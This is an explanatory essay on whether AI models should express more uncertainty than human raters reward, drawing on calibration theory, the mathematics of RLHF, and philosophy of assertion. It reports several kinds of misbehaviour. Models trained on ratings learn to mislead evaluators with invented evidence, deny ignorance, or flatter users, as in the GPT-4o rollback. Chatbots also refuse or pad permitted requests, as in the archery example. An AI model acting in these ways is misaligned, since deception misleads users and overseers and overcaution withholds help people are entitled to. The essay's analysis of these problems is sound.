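# Should an honest AI model hedge more than its raters reward?

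## Hedging, calibration and what raters reward

Large language models answer some questions almost without error and others little better than chance. How confidently an answer is worded can help the reader judge how reliable it is. Developers shape that wording partly by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters tend to mark down answers that admit doubt, so a model trained on their ratings may express more confidence than it has. Researchers and developers disagree about whether and how far to correct for this.

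Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mauritania, and the model is 70% likely to be right about capitals this obscure. It can reply "It's Nouakchott" or "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not certain." A fact-checker would grade these alike because they name the same city, but the reader is likely to act on them differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses this question to illustrate an experiment in which 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions, and chose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with a claim of certainty, so readers take the plain reply as a confident one.

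A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who scores or compares answers for training. A rater shown both replies would see that the plain one is shorter and sounds more knowledgeable. If the rater looks the fact up and finds that Nouakchott is correct, the hedge looks like a defect because it cast doubt on something true. This can happen even if the rater has no prejudice against hedging. A scrupulous rater who checks every fact, picking the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong, would pick the plain version 70 times over 100 questions of this kind. That rater knows whether the answer is right, but the model had to choose its words without knowing. A rater who doesn't check has to judge mostly by tone.

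### Hedges, caveats and abstention

A hedge is wording that signals an answer may be wrong, such as "I think" or "probably". Linguists call a word or phrase a weakener if it lowers the confidence a sentence conveys ("perhaps") and a strengthener if it raises it ("certainly"). People use both for reasons that have little to do with how sure they are. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review the linguistic research in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and note that speakers hedge out of politeness, especially with a manager or a teacher, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. Speakers also strengthen claims to persuade. A model that learned from human writing has presumably absorbed these habits, so a weakener in its output doesn't necessarily reflect doubt.

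A caveat is a warning or qualification added to an answer, and it doesn't always express doubt about that answer. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for a concise disclaimer on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance. A model could be sure that dizziness on standing up usually comes from a drop in blood pressure, and still add that severe or frequent episodes call for a doctor. That advice is sound, but it doesn't indicate how uncertain the explanation is, so anyone who counts it as a hedge will overestimate how much doubt the model expresses.

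A model that abstains goes further than hedging and declines to answer because it does not know. In the Mauritania case, it would withhold an answer that is right seven times in ten.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is how sure the model is by some other measure, such as how often its repeated answers agree. If a model answers "Nouakchott" in 70 of 100 fresh attempts at the same question, its internal confidence in that answer is 70% by this measure, however confident any single reply sounds.

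### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, a fraction p of the answers it gives at that level are correct. One answer can't show this either way. It takes a batch, such as 100 answers that the model gave while saying it was 70% sure:

| Stated confidence | Answers given | Answers right | Result |
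|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | Calibrated |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | Overconfident |
| 70% | 100 | 90 | Underconfident |

The last row shows too much hedging, which is as much a failure of calibration as the overconfidence in the row above it. Overconfidence encourages over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Underconfidence leads people to check answers they could have trusted, or to ignore the hedges altogether.

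Calibration alone doesn't make hedges useful, though. Take a model that is right on 99% of famous capitals and 41% of obscure ones, and that faces equal numbers of each. If it says "70% sure" every time, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch, and a reader still can't tell Paris from a coin flip. This is a form of blanket hedging: hedging nearly every answer, so that hedges no longer separate shaky answers from sound ones. (A proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true confidence earns the best expected score, would favour a model that said 99% and 41%.)

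Calibration is harder to measure when confidence is expressed in words rather than numbers. Studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues found people using and understanding "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Before anyone can check whether "I think it's Nouakchott" is calibrated, they have to decide what probability readers take from "I think".

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

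The usual method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later accounts still treat it as the standard recipe. It starts from a model that already follows instructions and goes like this:

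1. Paired answers. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples two or more answers to it.
2. The rater's choice. A rater says which answer is better. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The record of which answer won each pair is the preference data.
3. The reward model. A separate model learns from the preference data to predict how raters would score an answer, and gives any answer a single number, its reward.
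4. Training. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning scores into choices, relates the scores in step 3 to raters' preferences. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater picks A about 73% of the time.

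*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several methods now used after a model's initial training on text, alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. In Lambert's account, preference training mostly governs style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Whether an answer says "it's" or "I think it's" is almost purely a matter of style, so it falls within the part of training that raters control.

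### How a mild dislike of hedges grows

In step 4, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the starting model. Without it, the model could produce odd text that happens to score well. A number, β, sets the size of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as how heavily to penalize moving away from the starting model, so reward dominates when β is small.

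Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability, multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves a simple rule for the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

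In the Mauritania example, the starting model might give the hedged and plain replies equally often. If the hedged reply scores 1 point lower and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a hedge by exp(−1 / 0.5), or exp(−2), which is about 0.135. The hedged reply's share then falls from 50% to about 12%.

Compare that with what the raters wanted. A one-point gap means they still preferred the hedged reply 27% of the time. The trained model hedges less than half as often as that. Training has taken a leaning and turned it into something near a rule, and the smaller β is, the further it goes:

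| Raters pick the plain version | Reward gap | Hedged share, β = 1 | Hedged share, β = 0.5 | Hedged share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% of the time | 0.12 | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 70% of the time | 0.85 | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 73% of the time | 1.00 | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% |

The reward gap in the top row comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which works through how a shift in raters' choices from 50% to 53% enters the reward. A shift that small would be hard to notice in any one rater's work. The middle row shows the scrupulous rater from earlier, who has nothing against hedges but grades with hindsight. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, that rater's choices alone are enough to cut hedging from half of answers to about a sixth at β = 0.5.

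Real answers come in more than two versions, and they differ in length, detail and correctness as well as hedging. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a theorem that covers this general case. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with reward (strictly, with the exponential of the scaled reward) among the starting model's answers to a prompt. The paper focuses on models that agree with users' mistakes, but the theorem holds for any measurable trait, including plain wording. It also implies that training should change hedging less on questions where the starting model almost never or almost always hedges, because its answers vary little in that trait.

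These are statements about an ideal endpoint. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk caution that the actual change depends on the model's capacity and the optimisation procedure, so 12% is not a forecast for a particular chatbot. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, provided raters or the reward models that imitate them do score hedges lower, as Zhou and colleagues and, more recently, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found.

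Raters' rewards can also lead a model to hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin would probably be destroyed. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led raters to reward hedging, and the reward model picked this up. Developers therefore partly determine what raters reward. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults that the company intended to use as guidelines for its RLHF raters. A developer that dislikes the outcome can rewrite the instructions or adjust the reward, but it still has to decide what outcome it wants.

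### The question

When the wording that earns the best rating conveys more confidence than the model has, which should win, the rating or the confidence?

The question concerns only how an answer is worded. In the Nouakchott example, the answer itself stays the same. The pumpkin example falls outside the question because raters favoured wording that conveyed too little confidence, and a more direct answer would have been both more honest and shorter. The question also depends on the model's confidence being something a developer can measure, which Ouyang and colleagues doubted. They wrote that judging honesty means comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They had no way to determine that belief, so they measured whether the model's statements were true instead.

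Abstaining because of uncertainty is easy to confuse with refusing for reasons of safety or confidentiality. A model that refuses on safety grounds to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the chemistry. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should also decline to say whether their confidential instructions mention a particular word, even though they can see those instructions. These refusals withhold knowledge, whereas a model that abstains is reporting that it doesn't know. A developer could therefore resolve every question about hedging and still have to decide when its models should refuse.

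Ratings can also encourage flattery, or sycophancy, in the same way they can encourage overconfidence. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against the company's own specification. The two faults can occur separately, since the user who asks about Mauritania has expressed no view to flatter and the model can still sound too sure. A model can also hedge freely ("you may well be right about that") while endorsing a user's false claim.

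The developer then has three options. It can train the model to hedge more than raters reward, because overstating the model's confidence misleads the reader even when every word of the answer is true. It can train the model to give the direct answers users prefer, on the view that their preference is good evidence of what helps them and that a general warning about errors is enough. Or it can have the model hedge only where doubt would change what the reader does, such as when it is uncertain about a drug dose but not when it is uncertain about trivia.

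## The case for hedging more than raters reward

The case for overriding raters on this point doesn't depend on their being careless. It has four steps:

1. A plain answer tells the reader that the speaker is sure of it.
2. A rater usually judges an answer before learning whether it was right.
3. The rating therefore measures how good the answer looks.
4. One model answers millions of people, so even a small bias in its ratings leads to many errors.

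If all four hold, ratings shouldn't determine how confident a model sounds. A developer should train the model to hedge when its confidence is low, even if that lowers its ratings. The model would then hedge more than raters like, but still not on facts it is sure of, such as the capital of France.

### What a plain answer tells the reader

Philosophers have long argued about when a speaker may assert something, or state plainly that it is so. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. He thought this was because people who assert something imply that they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects further evidence. People often respond to a claim with "How do you know?", although the speaker never mentioned knowing. A speaker who then says "I think so" or "probably" has retreated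 from the original claim.

Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, you should assert something only if you know it. Some of the evidence for this comes from lotteries. Many people find it wrong to say flatly, before the draw, that a ticket in a large lottery will lose, even though it almost certainly will. If such a high probability isn't enough to justify a flat assertion, a model that is 70% likely to be right about the capital of Mauritania shouldn't say "It's Nouakchott".

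Other philosophers have proposed other rules. Vollet (2020) lists norms of truth, belief, reasonableness and warrant alongside knowledge. Jason Stanley would require certainty, Matthew Weiner only truth, and Jennifer Lackey that the claim be reasonable to believe. Paul Grice's maxim of quality, part of his account of how cooperative speakers behave, tells them not to say what they believe to be false or "lack adequate evidence" for. These rules disagree about Nouakchott:

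| Norm | What a plain assertion requires | "It's Nouakchott" at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The speaker is certain | Improper |
| Knowledge | The speaker knows it | Improper |
| Truth | The claim is true | Proper in the 70 cases out of 100 where it is right |
| Reasonable or justified belief | The speaker has good enough grounds to believe it | Depends on whether 70% is good enough |
| Grice's maxim of quality | The speaker has adequate evidence | Depends on what counts as adequate, which may vary with the setting |
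| Weak belief | The speaker thinks it is true | Proper |

A rater who checks every fact is in effect applying the truth norm, which is little help to a model that has to choose its words without knowing whether it is right.

The weak-belief norm is the main threat to step 1. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine Liam, who thinks a friend is 55% likely to bring Indian food for dinner. When asked what the friend will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would object. They argue that the standard for assertion varies with context and is lower where everyone accepts that little certainty is available. They call their view unorthodox, but if it is right, a plain answer at 70% confidence can be proper.

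One reply is that questions about capitals differ from questions about dinner plans, because someone who asks for a capital expects the answerer either to know it or to admit not knowing. Mandelkern and Dorst do give an example about a settled fact, in which a game-show contestant guesses, "The war started in 1760." But the contestant had already hedged by telling the host that they didn't know.

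The other reply draws on a distinction in Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* between what a speaker may say and what a listener takes away. On this account, a plain statement signals that the speaker knows, a hedge suspends that signal, and hedging persists in language because it alerts listeners to risk. Step 1 depends only on the signal, whichever norm for what a speaker may say is correct. The readers studied by Zhou and colleagues behaved as if they had received that signal.

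The same account limits how much a model should hedge. Van Elswyk argues that speakers who hedge strategically, to protect themselves, deprive listeners of grounds for a firmer belief. A model that hedged about Paris would do the same to its users. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which applies Grice's maxims to language models, holds that the weight of an assertion should be proportionate to the speaker's grounds for it. Needless hedging fails that standard, as does overconfidence.

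Some philosophers doubt that chatbots assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses Butlin and Viebahn's view that a system can assert only if those it talks to can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) ties assertion to the ability to be a cooperative speaker, but allows that systems without this ability may transmit knowledge in some other way. The case for hedging holds even if chatbots can't assert, because a reader who takes a guess for knowledge is misled whether or not the sentence counts as an assertion, and the developer can be held responsible for the wording even if the model can't.

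### What a rater can see

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much it matters that raters judge a chatbot before seeing how its advice turns out. They had 200 people shop in a simulated store for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and ask a chatbot which products had it. The shoppers decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

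| Model trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

For the model trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases served them. This strongly supports steps 2 and 3, at least in shopping. It bears less directly on hedging, because the model's typical fault was claiming features that the products lacked. The training ratings also came from a language model standing in for shoppers.

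Raters who are looking for mistakes can do badly too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and paid them double for a correct verdict. The researchers then trained the model with a reward model built from public votes between chatbots' answers. Evaluators approved the trained model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

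Collecting ratings after the outcome is known may not help hedges, though Liang and colleagues showed that it helps against false claims. The scrupulous rater had perfect hindsight and still mostly chose the plain version. Raters reward an answer for looking right when they rate it early and for having turned out right when they rate it late, but neither rating measures whether the wording matched the model's confidence when it wrote the answer. The case for hedging more than raters reward is therefore stronger than the four steps suggest, because the problem remains when raters learn the truth.

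### One model, many readers

Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put the number of active users at 500 million. Suppose each of them asks one question a week on which the model is 70% likely to be right, and unhedged wording leads one more reader in a hundred to accept the answer without checking it. Each week, readers would then accept 5 million more answers unchecked, and 1.5 million of those would be wrong.

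The other 3.5 million are right, and their readers saved themselves the trouble of checking. Scale multiplies the benefits of plain wording along with the harms, so scale alone can't show that a model should hedge more. But it does change how errors combine. Among thousands of human advisers, some are too sure and others too cautious, and a second opinion can expose the difference. A bias in one widely used model pushes all its readers the same way, and asking the same model again is a poor way to get a second opinion.

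### *The Polite Liar*

DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that RLHF produces confident speech that is indifferent to truth. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. DeVilling argues that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and politeness, none of which encodes truth, and that training on their ratings therefore optimises for the impression of reliability. For example, a chatbot with no access to shipping data might tell a customer to expect a parcel in three to five business days.

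The paper reports no new measurements, so its claims about raters depend on its citations, which give them little support. It says that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, citing *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). But in that study, people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The study didn't compare hedged answers with plain ones, and raters were told to consider whether a summary contained the same information as the post.

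DeVilling also asserts, at first with no source, that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues offer evidence for this, but DeVilling doesn't cite them. DeVilling cites Ayers and colleagues (2023), whose evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers on quality and empathy. Nobody independently assessed the accuracy of those answers, and DeVilling infers that presentation drove the preference. It may have, but the chatbot's answers could also have been better.

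The assumption that truth plays no part in the reward looks false for at least one large developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the correctness of answers among the things the company considers when it chooses reward signals.

The charge of indifference can be tested, though, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had tested it a few months earlier. They used the same kind of simulated store and varied what the chatbot knew about the feature a shopper wanted. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature:

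| What the model knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information about the feature, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% after. The researchers estimated its internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that this changed less than its claims did. They concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

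"Indifferent" is still a little too strong. After training, the model claimed the feature about 30 points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, so its claims still depended partly on the facts. Its errors also tended to be what a shopper would like to hear. The model was also small and was trained for shoppers' satisfaction, without the mixture of signals that OpenAI describes. The experiment shows that training for approval can remove most of a model's admissions of ignorance, but not that RLHF must do so.

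DeVilling is more persuasive on the gap between a model's internal confidence and its wording. A model might be 70% confident internally on each of 50 trivia questions and get 35 right, but always write "The answer is X." DeVilling calls this model calibrated but not humble. If calibration concerns stated confidence, the model is overconfident, and explaining its fault doesn't require a separate virtue of humility. DeVilling's comparison of weather forecasters supports the same conclusion. DeVilling prefers a forecaster who says "It might rain" to one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, but the second tells the listener more.

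Extra hedges can also be a way of saying nothing. Liang and colleagues count "weasel words" as a form of bullshit, as in the sales pitch "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." A developer that rewarded hedging words for their own sake could end up with a model that often writes this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

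Before release, the users who tried the new model in small-scale tests seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

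The fault OpenAI describes was flattery, not a lack of hedging. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI doesn't show that users rate an answer lower for including an honest "I think". But the episode shows that a developer can have good approval figures for a bad model, and has to decide what those figures mean. Anyone who thinks ratings should settle how a model words its answers has to explain why ratings are a more reliable guide to confidence than they were to flattery.

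### Is it paternalistic to override raters?

A developer that trains a model to hedge more than raters reward can seem to be claiming that it knows better than adults who prefer direct answers.

A hedge leaves readers free to choose, so it isn't paternalism in the usual sense of restricting people's choices for their own good. Someone who reads "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not certain" can still write down Nouakchott, or they can look it up, which they would have had less reason to do if the model had just said "Nouakchott." Hiding the doubt because readers dislike seeing it arguably takes more of the decision away from them. The developer also can't set the amount of hedging to suit its own taste, because calibration requires the model's stated confidence to match how often it is right.

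A second answer is that a developer that gives more weight to people's informed opinion than to their first reaction is still deferring to them. In the shopping study, the shoppers overturned their own first ratings a few minutes later, when they had more information. Following their later judgement barely reduced immediate satisfaction (3.69 against 3.74).

The objection succeeds against a developer that ignores explicit requests for unhedged answers. A user who asks for a best guess without qualifications knows the answer is a guess, so a plain answer doesn't mislead them, just as a contestant's guess doesn't mislead a game-show host. The case for more hedging concerns the default for users who have made no such request.

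### Don't users already know that AI makes mistakes?

If everyone treats a chatbot's answers as best guesses, a plain answer no longer signals knowledge, and step 1 fails. This could happen on Mandelkern and Dorst's account, because the standard for plain statements drops once it is common ground that little certainty is available. A developer could then display one warning that the model makes mistakes and leave its answers unhedged.

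Readers don't seem to have made that adjustment, since those in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied heavily on plain answers. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues knew the model could be wrong, because their job was to judge whether its answers were correct. They still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, partly because the model invented evidence. The study didn't test whether hedges would have protected them.

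Even a reader who fully accepts a general warning can't tell from it which answers need checking. Like blanket hedging, the warning applies as much to an answer about Paris as to one about an obscure capital.

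## The case for giving users the direct answers they prefer

Many of the caveats chatbots add to individual answers are no more useful to readers than a general warning. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) put the same 19 mental health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. About 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional. Twenty-one of the models added an AI or medical disclaimer to under 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. Differences in uncertainty about the cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the disclaimers must mostly come from how each developer trained its model.

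The wording also depended on who was asking. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, but gave patients and caregivers simpler, hedged advice about the same cases. (The clinicians' versions did name the diagnosis, which left a little less to be unsure about.)

The main argument for following users' preferences is that raters may mark down a sentence like "consult a professional" because it didn't help them. Supporters can add that an unsure model should look the answer up or think longer rather than leave the problem to the reader. They can also argue that a model can't protect people who have found it tiresome and switched to a less careful one.

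### What a caveat costs the reader

At four words a second, a 30-word caveat takes seven or eight seconds to read. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million users in spring 2025 had read one pointless caveat a week, they would have lost about a million hours a week in total. Having so many users is a reason to avoid padding as well as overconfidence. A caveat at the start of an answer wastes the most time, because readers have to get through it to find out whether there is an answer. But "I think" takes half a second to read, so this argument hardly applies to the hedge in "I think it's Nouakchott."

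Users' ratings can also correct for graders who favor long answers. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, scores each answer against a list of criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, though unnecessary length can make them less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A grader with a checklist may give credit for an extra caveat that a user would rather not read.

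People can prefer a direct answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe showing people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and telling them the true figure was 159. Although only the second range contains that figure, 90% thought the first estimate was better. The first missed by nine, but the second was so wide that it was nearly useless. In an earlier paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the same researchers suggested that people also trade accuracy against informativeness in predictions and diagnoses.

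This is good evidence that people dislike vagueness, but "I think it's Nouakchott" is as specific as the plain reply and also indicates how much to trust it. An answer as vague as 50–300 would be "It's somewhere in West Africa."

Yaniv and Foster also show how much precision people might have to give up to be calibrated. They asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 43% of the time, and the median person would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Few listeners would want ranges that wide. The narrow ranges were still informative, because people gave wider ones when their errors were larger (the average correlation was 0.76). A listener who knew that people's ranges run narrow could have learned a lot from them. A plain statement about a capital has no width, so it lacks even this rough signal unless the model puts its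 doubt into words.

How much weight a rating deserves depends on how the rater arrived at it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that they often have no genuine preference about routine factual content and rate it only because the task requires it. Questions about capitals are a clear example of such content. A user's complaint about being lectured is therefore better evidence of preference than a contractor's hurried choice between "It's" and "I think it's".

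### Looking it up instead

A model that is 70% sure of Mauritania's capital could run a search and be almost certain within seconds. When the answer is a known fact and the model has a search tool, searching is better than any hedge.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) explains that the test labels the uncertainty in its questions as reducible or irreducible. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and the model can deal with it by asking the user. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity, which the model can't remove by searching or thinking longer. If doctors don't know which of two treatments works better, the model has to say so to be honest.

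Users' preferences can also discourage longer thinking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, its slower reasoning model, because "users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut in February. Users can still choose a longer setting, but a developer that follows their preferences for both speed and directness may end up with a model that neither hedges nor checks its answers.

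### GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026 OpenAI acted on complaints that ChatGPT's most-used model was too cautious, a fault the company called "over-caveating". TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* reports that within a day of GPT-5.2's launch, people on Reddit were calling it "boring" and "too corporate". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that users felt "infantilized" when they wanted information and ChatGPT urged them to "take a breath". Some cancelled their subscriptions. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s new GPT-5.3 Instant* quotes an OpenAI researcher admitting that the models could seem "like a bit of a nanny".

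OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) said that the new model made fewer needless refusals and toned down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles". It also promised less "overly declarative phrasing", such as "Stop. Take a breath." The example suggests that OpenAI was referring to a commanding tone rather than overconfidence.

Its main before-and-after example is a request for help calculating the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant offered to help with the physics but not with hitting a real target at long range, explained that such help could make a weapon more effective, and listed the safe kinds of help it could give. The first formula came after more than 150 words of this. GPT-5.3 Instant said yes, asked for details such as the arrow's speed and the bow's draw weight, and calculated that an arrow shot at 300 feet per second would fly about 845 metres without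 air resistance.

The preamble that GPT-5.3 Instant dropped expressed no doubt about the physics. Both answers include the caveat about the physics that matters, and the newer one is more specific. In GPT-5.2 Instant's answer, the caveat was that drag makes its simple formula badly wrong over long distances. In GPT-5.3 Instant's, it was that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows that the older model's caution had little to do with uncertainty. When a user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's deal with the New York Mets without hedging, though that deal belonged to the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's deal with the Los Angeles Dodgers and called this "the clear answer". One example can't establish a pattern, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews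 research that supports the same conclusion, including a finding by Harsha and colleagues that models reported 94% confidence on average regardless of how good their explanations were. Users who complain about caveats may be complaining about a model that seldom signals real uncertainty.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often GPT-5.3 Instant expresses doubt, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a measure for health questions only. On HealthBench, the model's hedging under irreducible uncertainty scored 4.0% better than its predecessor's. This suggests that a developer can cut moralising without cutting honest doubt. But irreducible uncertainty concerns questions that medical research hasn't settled, and a model can learn from textbooks which questions those are. The score doesn't show whether the model expresses doubt when it lacks the information to answer,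 as in the Nouakchott example.

The card's other results are mixed. The overall HealthBench score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%, and the model did 10.1% worse at seeking context before referring someone elsewhere. In offline tests, it was also worse than GPT-5.2 Instant at avoiding disallowed sexual and self-harm content, though OpenAI saw no rise in bad self-harm responses when it tried the model with users. OpenAI doesn't link these results to the missing caveats, and Sherwood News reports that the researcher said the changes hadn't loosened safety controls.

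### Users who leave

Cancelled subscriptions hurt users as well as OpenAI's revenue if the people who leave get worse advice elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of an unhedged model accept 10 wrong answers in every 100 questions, that hedging would cut this to 8, and that users of a less reliable rival accept 15. Hedging would then do more harm than good only if more than about 29% of users left for the rival.

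There is little evidence that honest hedges drive away nearly that many people. In a forum post titled *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, one user blames "extreme hedging and over-caution" after an update in May 2026. But the phrase the user objects to, "I understand why you think that way…", is condescending rather than doubtful. OpenAI had said the same update made the model easier to read and more natural, so it is evidently also hard to predict what users will like.

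### Claude Mythos Preview on its own experiences

Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview hedged too much about its own experiences, a subject where the uncertainty is real. The model's 2026 system card reports that it often answered questions about them with lines such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic considers some hedging appropriate here, since the model probably can't observe its own internal states reliably, but it judged the model's attraction to the topic "excessive, and in some cases overly performative". Uncertainty was the main topic in half of 200 conversations between two copies of the model that had no set subject.

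Anthropic looked for the cause of the hedges with influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. These examples were often data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses at various stages of training, also describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Anthropic doesn't think the model was only repeating a scripted answer, because the hedges varied and drew on varied data.

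The doubt in these answers was partly Anthropic's own. The essay *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's Kyle Fish as saying that the company wanted Claude to express uncertainty that "reflects our genuine uncertainty". It also reports that two other developers' models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered that they didn't think they were conscious. These models probably didn't have much better evidence than Claude. When a developer decides how much doubt a model should express on a subject, the model's hedging is poor evidence of its own confidence, and users have reason to discount it.

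In interviews with Eleos AI Research, an outside group, Mythos Preview consistently listed hedging less among the changes it would like. This adds little to the case, since the constitution already describes excessive caution as a real risk.

The finding doesn't justify plainer answers on other subjects. Anthropic also had the model summarise employees' comments about its work, and the summary describes it as opinionated, sometimes to the point of overconfidence. So the model could hedge too little about its data even if it hedges too much about itself.

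### The errors that remain

OpenAI could fairly say that GPT-5.3 Instant gave users what they needed most, fewer mistakes. The company reported these falls in hallucinations, or false statements of fact, compared with "prior models". The last two columns are an illustration that assumes the older model made 1,000 errors and hedged a quarter of them, leaving 750 unhedged.

| Test | Reported fall | Errors left per 1,000 | Share the new model must hedge to leave 750 unhedged |
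|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law and finance, with web search | 26.8% | 732 | None |
| Medicine, law and finance, without it | 19.7% | 803 | 6.6% |
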